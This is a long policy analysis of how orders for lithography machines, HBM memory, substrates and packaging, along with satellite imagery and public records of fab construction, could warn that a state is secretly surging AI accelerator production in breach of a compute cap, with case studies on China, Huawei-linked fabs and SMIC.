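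The four-month build also assumes that the parts are ready. In 2025, ASML told Zeiss, which makes its optics, to prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers turned out to want in 2026. Immersion deliveries were therefore low in the first half of 2026, and ASML expected to make up the shortfall in the second half. After several years under a cap, suppliers would have less spare capacity and fewer trained staff, so recovery might take longer. That would give observers more time, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

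### What ten extra EUV machines could make

ASML's current EUV model can process 230 wafers an hour, according to the October results interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026). This rate is the only published input in the following calculation. We assume how much of that maximum a fab achieves in practice, how many layers it prints with EUV, and how many dies work. The calculation uses H100-sized dies, about 60 to a wafer.

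For the middle case:

- Ten machines running without a break for a 30-day month would make 10 × 230 × 24 × 30 = 1,656,000 exposures.
- At 50% of that maximum, because of maintenance, waiting and slower exposures, they would make 828,000.
- With 20 EUV layers per wafer, this is enough for 828,000 ÷ 20 = 41,400 wafers.
- If half of the 60 dies on each wafer work, the result is 41,400 × 30 = 1,242,000 dies.

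An accelerator built like the H100 has one such die, so ten machines could support about 1.2 million accelerators a month. Many newer designs use two large dies, which would halve the number. The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum output | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| EUV layers per wafer | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| Wafers a month | 20,000 | 41,000 | 66,000 |
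| Share of dies that work | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Single-die accelerators a month | 480,000 | 1.2 million | 2.8 million |

No state could turn ten machines into that many accelerators without also expanding the rest of the supply chain. The middle case requires 6.2 million stacks of HBM a month, while CXMT was forecast to make about two million in all of 2026. The leading memory makers also use EUV to print their chips, so some of the ten machines might have to go to memory production.

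Even so, the calculation suggests that lithography orders have a serious weakness as a warning sign. Half a million accelerators would be enough for a dangerous breach, but would need only about four months of work from one EUV machine in the middle case, and between two and eleven months across the whole range. A state with a few dozen machines could free that capacity by making fewer phone processors. Machine orders can therefore warn of an attempt to build a much larger industry, but a state could make hundreds of thousands of accelerators without ordering anything from ASML.

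### Machines for phones and memory

Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. They may use the machines to make HBM for accelerators or ordinary memory for laptops. Dassen told analysts in July that both were growing and that it was hard to know the ratio between them, because customers had recently moved some production from one to the other as prices changed. From ASML's point of view, the underlying memory chips are the same. Outsiders see only the sales total, so they are unlikely to be able to tell how much of the equipment will make HBM.

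Orders for machines that make logic chips can also reflect demand for products other than AI accelerators. Chipmakers are buying machines for 3-nanometre production to supply AI accelerators, but the same lines can make phone processors. ASML was also selling more to Chinese logic makers in 2026. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) lists electrical grids, AI, computers and smartphones among the uses of the Chinese companies' chips.

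The current boom makes any single order even harder to interpret. By mid-July 2026 ASML had raised its sales forecast for the year twice, and between April and July it increased its planned output for 2027. To recognize an unusual order, an observer needs to know the usual level, which has been rising with every set of results.

### China's purchases ahead of controls

US-led export restrictions prevent ASML from selling EUV machines or its best DUV machines to China. They allow sales of less capable DUV machines, which can still make relatively advanced chips, and Chinese companies bought very large numbers of these while they could. The House Select Committee found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. In 2024 China spent $38 billion on products and services from ASML, Applied Materials, KLA, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and other large foreign suppliers.

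China's share of ASML's sales then fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Vifflin and Sterling, and the company expected about 20% for 2026.

Analysts could follow this buying spree in ASML's published results as it happened, but they could not determine its purpose from those results. A company that expects an export ban will buy early even if it intends only to keep making simple chips, and a government preparing a surge would buy the same machines. The purchases also make later orders a weaker warning sign, because China could begin a surge with machines it bought in 2024. The relevant orders would then be several years old, and new orders might even be falling.

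Export control officials can also be slow to recognise an advanced fab. The committee cites a Reuters report that Huali Microelectronics was preparing a 7-nanometre production line in Shanghai with unidentified suppliers. The company was not on the American list of restricted firms at the time. The committee warns that the fab may have all the machines it needs by the time the United States and its allies agree to restrict it.

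### More output without new machines

A state can also get more output from machines it already has. ASML sells upgrades for every version of its EUV and immersion machines, and Dassen said many rely mainly on software and take little machine time to install. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third, with €3.7 billion expected in the fourth. ASML reports service and upgrades together, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much new capacity its customers have bought.

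ASML has developed a more powerful light source that it expects to raise the output of its EUV machines from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026). If ASML could fit the new source to existing machines, upgrading 20 of them would add as much capacity as buying ten new ones at the old speed. The state could then expand production without ordering new lithography machines, as long as the fab's other machines could keep up. An agreement that required ASML to report orders would therefore have to include upgrades.

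Chinese fabs were upgrading older DUV machines without ASML, using second-hand parts and outside engineers, according to a December 2025 Financial Times report cited by the committee. The upgrades were enough to sustain 7-nanometre production of phone and AI chips. ASML's results include the 25 used lithography machines it sold in the first three quarters of 2026, but they may not include used machines that one chipmaker sells to another. China may eventually not need foreign machines at all, though its own EUV machine is still a prototype.

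Inspections could fill some of these gaps, but they are slow under current export controls. American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to check a machine in China. A visit can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors.

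## Contracts for memory, substrates and packaging

A state that gets more dies from its existing machines still needs memory, a substrate and a packaging slot for each extra accelerator. It orders these much later than lithography machines, so the orders give less warning, but they are a clearer sign of accelerator production. Orders for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are the clearest sign, because HBM is too expensive for phones and laptops.

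Some AI chips do not use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) describes inference hardware that uses LPDDR5X, a type of phone and laptop memory, or has memory chips bonded directly to the processor. Training-class accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend series still need HBM, so a state that wanted to train new models would have to buy or make it.

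Substrates and advanced packaging are less specific to AI accelerators, because large server processors and network chips use them too. The table compares the three inputs. The HBM entries are based mainly on company statements and published production times. The contract lengths and delivery times for substrates and packaging are estimates.

| Input | Main suppliers | Usual contract | Time from order to delivery, late 2026 | Where orders surface |
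|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Up to five years, with deposits | More than six months with priority; otherwise possibly after 2029 | Quarterly results, Korean equipment filings, Korean export data |
| Package substrates | Ibiden, Unimicron and several others | About a year; longer if the customer helps pay for a plant | Two to four months for an existing design, if materials are available | Taiwanese monthly revenue, quarterly results, expansion plans |
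| Advanced packaging | TSMC; also ASE and Amkor | Capacity reserved about a year ahead | One to two months on a free line; about a year for a new line | TSMC's results, Taiwanese monthly revenue, equipment orders |

### HBM contracts

SK hynix took half of all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung a third and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. All three firms used to sell memory mostly on short contracts, but in October SK hynix (2026) announced long-term agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, covering more than half of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company said its ordinary memory and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029 when volumes still under negotiation were counted, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says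 DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026).

Customers were asking for more than twice what SK Hynix could supply, according to a report on the same earnings call by 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. In a shortage, buyers often ask for more than they need, hoping to get enough, so SK Hynix takes deposits, as ASML does. It had also settled HBM prices and volumes for all of 2027.

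Micron publishes more financial detail. Its customers had committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, under long-term agreements by September 2026, up from $22 billion in June, according to The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. The revenue still to come under those agreements rose from about $100 billion to $150 billion in one quarter.

These numbers are so large that a surge could be hard to notice in them. Suppose a state wants half a million accelerators with eight HBM stacks each, or four million stacks. If a stack costs between $500 and $1,000 (an assumption, since contract prices are secret), the order is worth $2 billion to $4 billion. SK Hynix sold about $78 billion of memory in the third quarter of 2026. Spread over six months, the order would add between 1% and 3% to its sales.

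Buyers' names would be more useful than the total, but suppliers rarely disclose them. SK Hynix went from 10 long-term customers to 14 between July and October, and Korea JoongAng Daily could not establish whether any were Chinese. Korean media had reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance wanted long-term agreements for server memory, in some cases until 2035.

SK Hynix publishes its results about four weeks after each quarter ends, so a new contract takes one to four months to show up in them. HBM ordered for a working fab takes at least eight to ten months to end up in running accelerators. An analyst who recognised the surge from the results at once would therefore have four to nine months of warning. However, one extra customer among 14 is unlikely to convince anyone, so the analyst would need other evidence.

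Five-year contracts also make a compute cap harder to verify. A company that signed one in 2026 would still be receiving memory in 2031. If a cap took effect in 2028, the company could break it without placing a new order. Inspectors would have to check that buyers had cut back their existing contracts, and outsiders can see a cutback less easily than a new order.

### Stacking machines and Korean exports

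To make more HBM, a memory maker needs more thermo-compression bonders, which stack memory chips using heat and pressure. South Korea's Hanmi Semiconductor is the leading supplier, and under Korean stock exchange rules it must disclose some of its orders almost immediately. On 8 June 2026 it disclosed a sale of 44.2 billion won ($28.7 million) to SK Hynix. Industry watchers put the price of a bonder at around 3 billion won and concluded that the order was for about 15, according to The Korea Herald's *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4*.

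This document is unusually informative because it gave outsiders the buyer, value, delivery date and product on the day of the contract. 김 reports in *SK하이닉스, 한미반도체에 TC본더 442억원 발주…HBM4 생산 확대 신호탄* that the contract's title specifies machines for making HBM4, the newest generation in production, and that its dates run from 8 June to 2 September. Journalists also named a likely destination, the M15X plant in Cheongju, which SK Hynix expects to reach full capacity by the end of the year.

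The bonders arrived in less than three months. Packaging, testing and server installation take another two to four months. The first accelerators could therefore be running five to seven months after such an order, plus the time to install the bonders and stack the memory. The wait for bonders may grow, as Hanmi has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*).

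A buyer could also keep its orders out of the filings by keeping each one small. The exchange generally requires a company of Hanmi's size to disclose contracts worth at least 5% of its previous year's sales. The June order was worth 7.66% of those sales, which puts the threshold at about 29 billion won, just above the price of nine bonders.

Exports of finished HBM appear in trade statistics. South Korea publishes provisional export totals after the first 10 and 20 days of each month, and more detailed figures by product and country in the middle of the following month. The public figures do not list HBM separately, so analysts often use exports of multichip memory to Taiwan as a proxy, because TSMC packages most of the world's accelerators there.

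These figures are published quickly, but the memory is already finished when it crosses the border. Only packaging, testing and installation remain, and these take two to four months. The detailed statistics appear two to six weeks after a shipment, which leaves between half a month and three and a half months of warning.

The destination largely determines how visible the shipments are. Four million extra HBM stacks would be harder to notice among Taiwan's large existing imports than in a country that had never packaged accelerators. A Korean memory maker could also use a Korean packaging partner, in which case the HBM would leave the country only as part of finished accelerators.

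### Substrates, build-up film and glass cloth

A substrate maker starts with a stiff core of resin reinforced with woven glass. It adds thin insulating layers to both sides, drills tiny holes in each layer with a laser and plates copper wiring onto it. The layers are made from build-up film, nearly all of which comes from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company that developed the film from its work on amino acids. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of the T-glass, the best glass cloth for the core. T-glass expands very little when heated, which keeps a large package from warping and cracking its connections.

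This gives an outsider two companies to watch instead of a dozen substrate makers. But PC and server processors also use build-up film, and phone chips also use substrates with low-expansion glass cloth. When T-glass ran short in 2025, phone companies competed for it with the makers of AI chips. Accelerators use far more material per package, though, because their substrates are several times larger than a PC processor's and have more layers. A sudden rise in film or cloth sales while PC and phone sales are flat would therefore be suspicious.

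New capacity takes years to add. Nittobo has to build furnaces to melt the glass and train people to weave very fine yarn without defects, and it planned its main expansion for around 2027. Ibiden spent several years preparing a large substrate plant at Ono, in central Japan, which it planned to open in late 2025. Companies announce such projects to their shareholders years in advance, but the projects normally serve many customers, so they cannot be linked to one buyer's plans.

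Orders for substrates become public later and in less detail. Companies listed in Taiwan, including Unimicron, must publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the next. But a substrate costs much less than the HBM above it, so half a million of them would barely change a large supplier's sales. The supplier's own staff would learn more, because each substrate fits one package design and an engineer who sees the drawing can tell how many memory stacks the package will hold.

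### Packaging capacity and equipment

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. Analysts estimate it was around 35,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and roughly twice that a year later, with further large increases planned for 2026. These wafers carry interposers, not dies. If about 16 large packages fit on each wafer, half a million accelerators need about 31,000 wafers, which is less than half a month of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

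TSMC could therefore package a dangerous number of accelerators without buying any equipment, just as a large fab could make the dies without new lithography machines. Its packaging lines were full in 2026, so other customers would have noticed such an order because it would have delayed theirs. If TSMC had spare capacity, it could fill the order without delaying anyone else's, and only TSMC and the buyer would know about it.

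A state without TSMC's cooperation would need its own packaging line, and its equipment orders would be more revealing. Hanmi sells five bonders for joining processors and HBM on one interposer (조, 2026, *한미반도체, SEDEX서 HBM4·차세대 패키징 장비 선보여*). The customers are contract chipmakers and specialist packaging firms. Few products other than accelerators combine these parts, so an order from a company that has never made accelerators would be a strong sign.

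One such order surfaced in September 2026, when Li (2026) reported in *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab* that Hanmi would supply advanced packaging equipment to Terafab. The factory was still being planned when the trade press found the order, but the press already knew about the project.

### From a memory order to accelerators

The number of stacks in an HBM contract sets a limit on the number of accelerators:

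**A = S × y ÷ k**

A is the number of working accelerators, S is the number of good stacks delivered, k is the number of stacks in each package, and y is the share of packages that work after assembly. A faulty joint can ruin a whole package, including its memory, so y matters even if every stack was good on arrival.

Take an invented contract for 10 million stacks. With eight stacks per package and a packaging yield of 90%:

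- 10,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,250,000 packages
- 1,250,000 × 0.9 = 1,125,000 working accelerators

The same contract would support 1.8 million accelerators with five stacks each, as in the H100, but only 750,000 with 12 each, as in some newer designs. An observer who knows the size of the contract but not the design can misestimate the number of accelerators by a factor of more than two.

Patel and colleagues estimate that 13 million memory stacks would be enough for 1.6 million accelerators, which implies that Huawei's Ascend 910C needs about eight. At that rate, the two million Chinese-made stacks they forecast for 2026 would support about 250,000 accelerators, the low end of their range. The House Select Committee describes the 910C as roughly comparable to an H100, so the number of 910C packages is also a rough count of H100-equivalents.

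The height of the stacks also affects how many accelerators a contract can supply. In 2026 some customers asked SK Hynix for stacks of eight memory chips instead of 12. The 10 million stacks in the example contain 120 million chips if each is 12 high. The same chips could make 15 million eight-high stacks, enough for almost 1.7 million accelerators. Each accelerator would have less memory, although *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports SK Hynix's view that larger memory chips in the next generation would make up for much of the difference. An inspector should therefore ask for the number of memory chips in a contract as well as the number of stacks.

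### The scarcest input

A package with one part missing is useless, so the scarcest input determines how many accelerators a state can make. Suppose the buyer of those 10 million stacks also has:

- logic dies for 2 million accelerators
- packaging capacity for 600,000
- substrates for 400,000

It can make 400,000 accelerators, with about 6.4 million stacks left over. An analyst who saw only the HBM contract would have overestimated the surge almost threefold.

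This happened on a smaller scale in China in 2025. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship 805,000 Ascend accelerators that year, but calculated that it could have shipped 1,175,000 with enough memory for every die. Anyone estimating Huawei's output from SMIC's wafer count would have overestimated it by almost half.

A missing substrate order is only mildly reassuring, however. HBM takes more than six months to make and substrates take perhaps two to four months, so a sensible buyer orders the memory first. For the first few months, a surge therefore looks the same as a harmless purchase of spare memory. The buyer might also be stockpiling the memory, or have a domestic substrate supplier that observers do not know about.

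The scarcest input also changes. Micron's president, Manish Bhatia, called memory "the chief constraint in AI" in September 2026, ahead of logic chips and power. He had a commercial interest in stressing the scarcity of memory, but SK Hynix's order book supports his claim. New plants will ease the shortage only slowly. Micron expects the first wafers from new sites in mid-2027, followed by several quarters of ramping up. Most of the extra construction spending it announced in September is for cleanrooms opening in late 2028 or later, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026). If a cap reduced legal accelerator production, much of this capacity would become idle, and a violator would no longer have to wait for it.

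### Chinese HBM

China is the main place where most of these signs could disappear, because its accelerator makers could buy from domestic suppliers. In late 2026, memory was still the weak point in this domestic supply. The United States has banned HBM exports to China since December 2024, and Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

CXMT is the closest. It has sent samples of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year, with an expansion in 2027. Two people told Reuters, in the report carried by The Standard, that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT's memory performed more like the older HBM3. CXMT went ahead anyway because its customers could not get enough memory elsewhere.

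The forecast of two million Chinese stacks in 2026 now looks too high, unless another manufacturer is making them. Huawei might have another source. In March it launched the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with 112 gigabytes of HBM that Huawei designed itself, but it has not named the memory's manufacturer. Outsiders learned that this memory existed when Huawei announced the product, and eight months later they still did not know which factory made it.

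Even published capacity figures can be hard to use when the unit is unclear. CXMT is building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), with a reported capacity of about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is one stack, the plant could supply about 45,000 eight-stack accelerators a year. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could produce about 470,000 good stacks a month, enough for 700,000 such accelerators a year, assuming 500 memory chips per wafer, eight chips per stack and a 25% yield.

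CXMT's three working fabs can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, so using 30,000 for HBM would take a tenth of their combined capacity. The company lacks experience with HBM and the special equipment to make it, but Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that it could still buy machines for through-silicon vias from Japanese suppliers and that it had stockpiled several years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024. Older bonders would also work, but more slowly. Foreign equipment sales may therefore be a weak sign of a surge in Chinese HBM production.

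CXMT listed its shares in Shanghai in July 2026, and its prospectus describes no HBM project. Outsiders' information about its HBM comes mainly from anonymous sources. CXMT is also building ordinary memory fabs that could help double its capacity, so new buildings and growing revenue don't indicate HBM production.

Prices might be more useful. Chinese buyers were paying several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels in 2026. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies had raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. If those prices fell sharply while demand stayed strong, the most likely explanation would be a new supply of memory, either domestic or smuggled. A Chinese surge would probably also leave some traces abroad in the substrate supply chain, since Chinese substrate makers most likely still depend on Ajinomoto for their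 film.

### Stores of components

All these estimates assume that a state orders components after deciding to break the cap. If it has already stored dies and HBM, the orders may be years old, and the lead time falls to two to four months.

China's purchases in 2024 show how quickly a stockpile can grow. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, enough for about 860,000 910C accelerators. They published the estimate in September 2025. With the dies already stockpiled as well, the first accelerators could have been running long before then.

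Some HBM arrived after the controls took effect, attached to chips that did not work. Patel and his co-authors traced this trade to CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. They believe it stopped after they exposed it, because the companies' revenue returned to normal. Customs forms list such shipments as packaged chips rather than memory.

HBM is also easy to hide. A stack is about 11 millimetres square and less than a millimetre thick. Eight million stacks, enough for a million accelerators, would fit in one shipping container even in ordinary trays. Logic dies take up similarly little room.

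Stored parts have drawbacks. A logic die works only with the type of memory its designers chose, so a store of HBM2E is useless for a chip designed for HBM4, and a state that relies on its store will be limited to old designs. Substrates are harder to buy in advance, since each fits only one package design, and build-up film has to be kept cold and used within a limited time. A state with plenty of dies and memory might still have to order substrates when it decided to break the cap. Delivery would take two to four months, and packaging and installation another two to four, so the order would come four to eight months before the first accelerators ran. If a well-prepared state had stored finished substrates too, the only remaining sign would be a busy packaging line.

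## Fab construction seen from satellites and public records

A large fab is much harder to hide than a container of memory chips, since it covers several football fields and takes about two years to build. Satellite images can show construction fairly reliably, but analysts usually also need documents to establish that the building is a fab. It is harder still to find out whether the fab will make accelerators, and outsiders may still disagree about that after construction is finished.

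### The stages of construction

Builders first clear and level the ground, then pour very heavy foundations, because lithography machines cannot tolerate vibration. The main building is a wide, nearly windowless block, often 200 metres or more along a side. Long steel trusses span the cleanroom so that few columns interrupt the floor. At this point the building looks much like a warehouse or a data centre.

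The equipment around a fab is more distinctive than the building itself. A fab uses large amounts of nitrogen, so it usually has a gas yard with storage tanks and a tall, thin column that separates nitrogen from air. It also has a plant to purify water and another to treat wastewater. Scrubbers on or beside the roof wash acids out of the exhaust air. Data centres also need cooling towers and a substation, but they don't need the gas column or the scrubbers.

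The table adapts the sequence of stages in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which covers data centres. The details about fabs come from general industry knowledge, and most of the resolutions are estimates.

| Stage | What shows from above | Resolution needed | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare soil, fences, new roads | 10 m | Almost everything about the project |
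| Foundations | Concrete slabs, grid of columns | 1 m or finer | The building's purpose |
| Frame and roof | Wide trusses, then a large flat roof | 50 cm for the frame, 10 m for the roof | Fab, warehouse or data centre |
| Utilities | Gas column, tanks, water basins, scrubbers, substation | 50 cm | Logic or memory, simple or advanced |
| Machine installation | Trucks and crates, on the right day | 50 cm | Which machines, and how many |
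| Operation | Heat from the roof, exhausts and cooling towers | About 3.5 m, thermal | Which chips |

### What satellites can and cannot show

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free optical images of most places about every five days. Each pixel is 10 metres across, so a building of 200 by 400 metres covers 800 pixels. An analyst can see the soil change colour and a roof appear, but a cooling fan is smaller than one pixel. With 50-centimetre pixels, the same building covers 320,000 pixels, and an analyst can pick out individual tanks and fans.

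Commercial satellites can take high-resolution images of a site daily if the weather allows. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a recent image of this kind costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A government could easily afford one a month for every large building site it was worried about. Volunteers rely more on free archives, which have few recent images, so they often discover a stage of construction months after it happened.

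Clouds often block optical satellite images in rainy regions. Radar satellites send out their own signals, so they work at night and through cloud. Europe's free radar images have a resolution of about 20 metres, and the best commercial ones have a resolution finer than one metre. Radar shows metal frames and tanks well, but its images are harder to interpret than optical ones.

Thermal images could help show whether a finished building is in use. A working cleanroom moves and cools air day and night, so it should give off more heat than an empty shell. The British company SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026. The FAS proposes further research on thermal imaging of data centres, so the method is not yet proven even for those buildings.

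None of these satellites can show the inside of a building. At TSMC's first Arizona fab, most of the work between the finished shell and commercial production took place indoors, so it would have been difficult to tell from above whether engineers were filling the shell with machines or a government was keeping it empty as a reserve.

Satellites can still give a long warning if the violator starts from bare ground. The gas plant and scrubbers might appear 12 to 15 months after construction begins, a guess based on how long TSMC took to finish the Arizona shell. The first accelerators would start running 26 to 52 months after construction begins, so an observer who recognised the fab as soon as the plant and scrubbers appeared would have 11 to 40 months of warning.

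### A test on two data centres

A trained imagery analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's satellite project wrote the FAS study, which examined one data centre under construction and another already in operation. The study is a useful test of these methods, although neither site is a fab.

The first site was in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where dated images were compared with announcements by the developer, Khazna. An image from May 2024 already showed fenced yards and storage units, five months before Khazna announced the project. On 15 October Khazna said it had broken ground, and a free image from the previous day, at 10-metre resolution, supported this. It showed the outline of the site and a dark line, which a sharper image a month later showed was a road under construction.

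Khazna's later announcements were less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised that the centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

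The second site, used to practise identifying equipment, was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Records from the local utility gave the capacities of two substations as 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the bigger one, which suggested another 150 megawatts. That estimate matched the utility's announcement. Epoch AI's method, which estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus. The range includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide for precise work.

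A violation at Colossus was also visible from the air. xAI had permits available for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The locations of both sites were known before the study began, so it tests how well images can track a known project, not how often they would reveal a secret one. The FAS doubts that analysts could find large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings may look too ordinary.

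The methods for dating construction and checking company announcements should work as well for fabs as for data centres. Early images of the foundations may also show the size of the future cleanroom, much as they can show a data centre's planned rows of racks. But Epoch AI's cooling method has no good equivalent for chip production. Most of a data centre's electricity goes into its computers, so its power is a rough guide to its computing capacity. A fab's power use depends on its machines and manufacturing process, and the same electricity could produce accelerators or phone processors.

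Analysts of nuclear sites also infer a building's purpose from its equipment. Hindustan Times' *Satellite images from China show expansion of secret nuclear weapons facilities* describes a site in Sichuan with a 360-foot ventilation stack. The analyst Renny Babiarz thought its layout resembled that of foreign plants that make plutonium cores for warheads. Such comparisons are easier for fab analysts, because many fabs operate openly and their owners publish photographs of them.

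### Permits, power, gas and tenders

Public records can show that a building is a fab before its equipment appears. An application for an environmental permit may list the chemicals the plant will use, and fabs use an unusual combination, including hydrofluoric acid and several fluorinated gases. The application may also give the wafer size and how many wafers the owner plans to process each month.

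A planned power connection indicates the size of the project. A large advanced fab can need 100 megawatts or more, and utilities often have to announce or seek approval for a connection that big. However, a substation next to the site can be misleading because it may serve other customers.

Industrial gas companies often build a plant beside a new fab under a long-term contract, which they may announce to investors. A large nitrogen plant suggests a fab, although steelworks and chemical plants also need one. An unusually large supply of hydrogen might suggest EUV machines, which use it to keep their mirrors clean.

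Tenders, which are public invitations to bid on contracts, are sometimes the best clues to what a fab will make. A tender for cleanroom construction only shows that the building is probably a fab or something similar. A tender for machines that make through-silicon vias suggests the fab will make HBM or do advanced packaging. Tenders for machines that make logic chips are less informative, since the same machines can make phone processors as well as AI accelerators.

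In that case, information about the customer or the finished product may help more than information about the building. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has up to 286 megawatts for AI computers. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study the site, but Huawei's own documents about the servers suggested that much of the site was for AI.

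A government planning a violation could exempt a project from permits, classify its tenders, or describe an advanced fab as a plant for simple chips. But it would have a harder time making the missing records look normal. If every other large fab in the country has a public environmental assessment, a huge building without one deserves a closer look.

### The fabs linked to Huawei

Identifying the purpose of a fab can take a long time even when the building is in plain view, as happened with a group of fabs in China. Construction of a large complex in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen near Huawei's headquarters, began in 2022. By 2023, rumours were already circulating that Huawei was involved in building five fabs, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*.

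In *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (October 2024), Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala described a much wider network of companies that they believed Huawei controlled, including makers of logic chips, memory, materials and chipmaking machines. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, after spending almost nothing in 2022. That spending would have made the network the world's fourth-largest buyer, with more than half of the equipment coming from American companies.

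That December the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, added 140 entities to its Entity List, including some of the Huawei-linked fabs. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to companies on the list.

The most detailed public account of Guanlan came in spring 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Huawei was behind three plants there. According to TrendForce's summary, one plant was Huawei's own, and two start-ups ran the others. SiCarrier makes chipmaking machines, and SwaySure makes memory. The Italian site TecnoAndroid adds that the start-ups' plants were completed in 2024 and that Huawei's plant was to make 7-nanometre phone processors and Ascend accelerators. Huawei denied links with the start-ups.

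The satellite images showed that the plants had grown quickly and shared a distinctive style. But the newspaper also relied on people familiar with the project and on visits to the area, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The shared style might suggest a common owner or architect, but it could not show that one of the plants would make Ascend dies.

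Others soon disputed which plant was Huawei's. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, cited sources who thought the building the Financial Times had attributed to Huawei probably belonged to SwaySure, which makes memory. A satellite analysis by the Korean outlet The Elec suggested SwaySure had three fabs. Outsiders had good images of the complex but could not agree on whether one of its largest buildings would contribute logic dies or memory to accelerator production.

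The evidence was still uncertain in July 2026. Li (2026), in *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence*, reported that Huawei was working with SwaySure and the Chinese government on a memory fab in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) put Huawei's network at 11 or more fabs and suggested that Huawei wanted its own supply of HBM. That article drew on earlier media reports and analysts' posts, so it adds little independent evidence. Huawei denied that the network existed.

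The recognition lag was about a year if the rumours of 2023 count, and about three years if observers waited for the Financial Times report. heise online reports that Huawei's own plant was already operating by then. If so, anyone who waited that long had at most five to ten months of warning, which is the time a working fab needs to produce its first running accelerators. Intelligence agencies may have recognised the fabs earlier, but they have not published a date.

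### The SMIC wafer bridge

Even after officials identify a fab, they may misjudge where it ends. SMIC has two buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed passage with an automated overhead track that carries wafers. Patel and colleagues argue that this makes the buildings effectively one fab, but American export rules treated them as two. One was on the Entity List because it made advanced chips, while SMIC could import many kinds of machine for the other by saying that it made only simple chips there.

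With the bridge, SMIC could install a restricted machine in the less restricted building, send a wafer across for a single step, and bring it back. The machine would stay at the address on its licence, so an inspector who checked only its location would find nothing wrong.

McCaul (2024), as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* that this arrangement let officials refuse to license a machine for SMIC South, the company's most advanced line, yet approve the same machine for the connected building. The evidence that SMIC used the bridge to break the rules is circumstantial. McCaul argued that SMIC South could not have made 7-nanometre chips without American tools and parts, so some of the licensed items must have ended up there.

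Patel and his co-authors found other fabs in similar positions. Pengjin, a start-up not on the Entity List, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic chips that is on the list. Another fab not on the list stood next to SMIC. Satellite images can show a bridge or a neighbouring building, but a truck carrying a machine across the road would attract no attention.

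The December 2024 US rules kept the site-by-site approach. They effectively blocked shipments to SMIC in Beijing but allowed case-by-case sales of certain items to SMIC in Shanghai, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). SwaySure and another Huawei-linked chipmaker also received case-by-case treatment for some technology. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) objected that the rules still let suppliers ship advanced technology to listed fabs connected to unlisted ones by bridges or tunnels.

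Warehouses make it even harder to track machines by address. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) specified that no new licence is needed to move a machine from a warehouse to a fab in the same country if that fab was the intended user when the machine was exported. This is reasonable for an honest buyer, but customs records may show only the warehouse. Patel and his colleagues warn that a Chinese company could then move the machine into any fab it liked.

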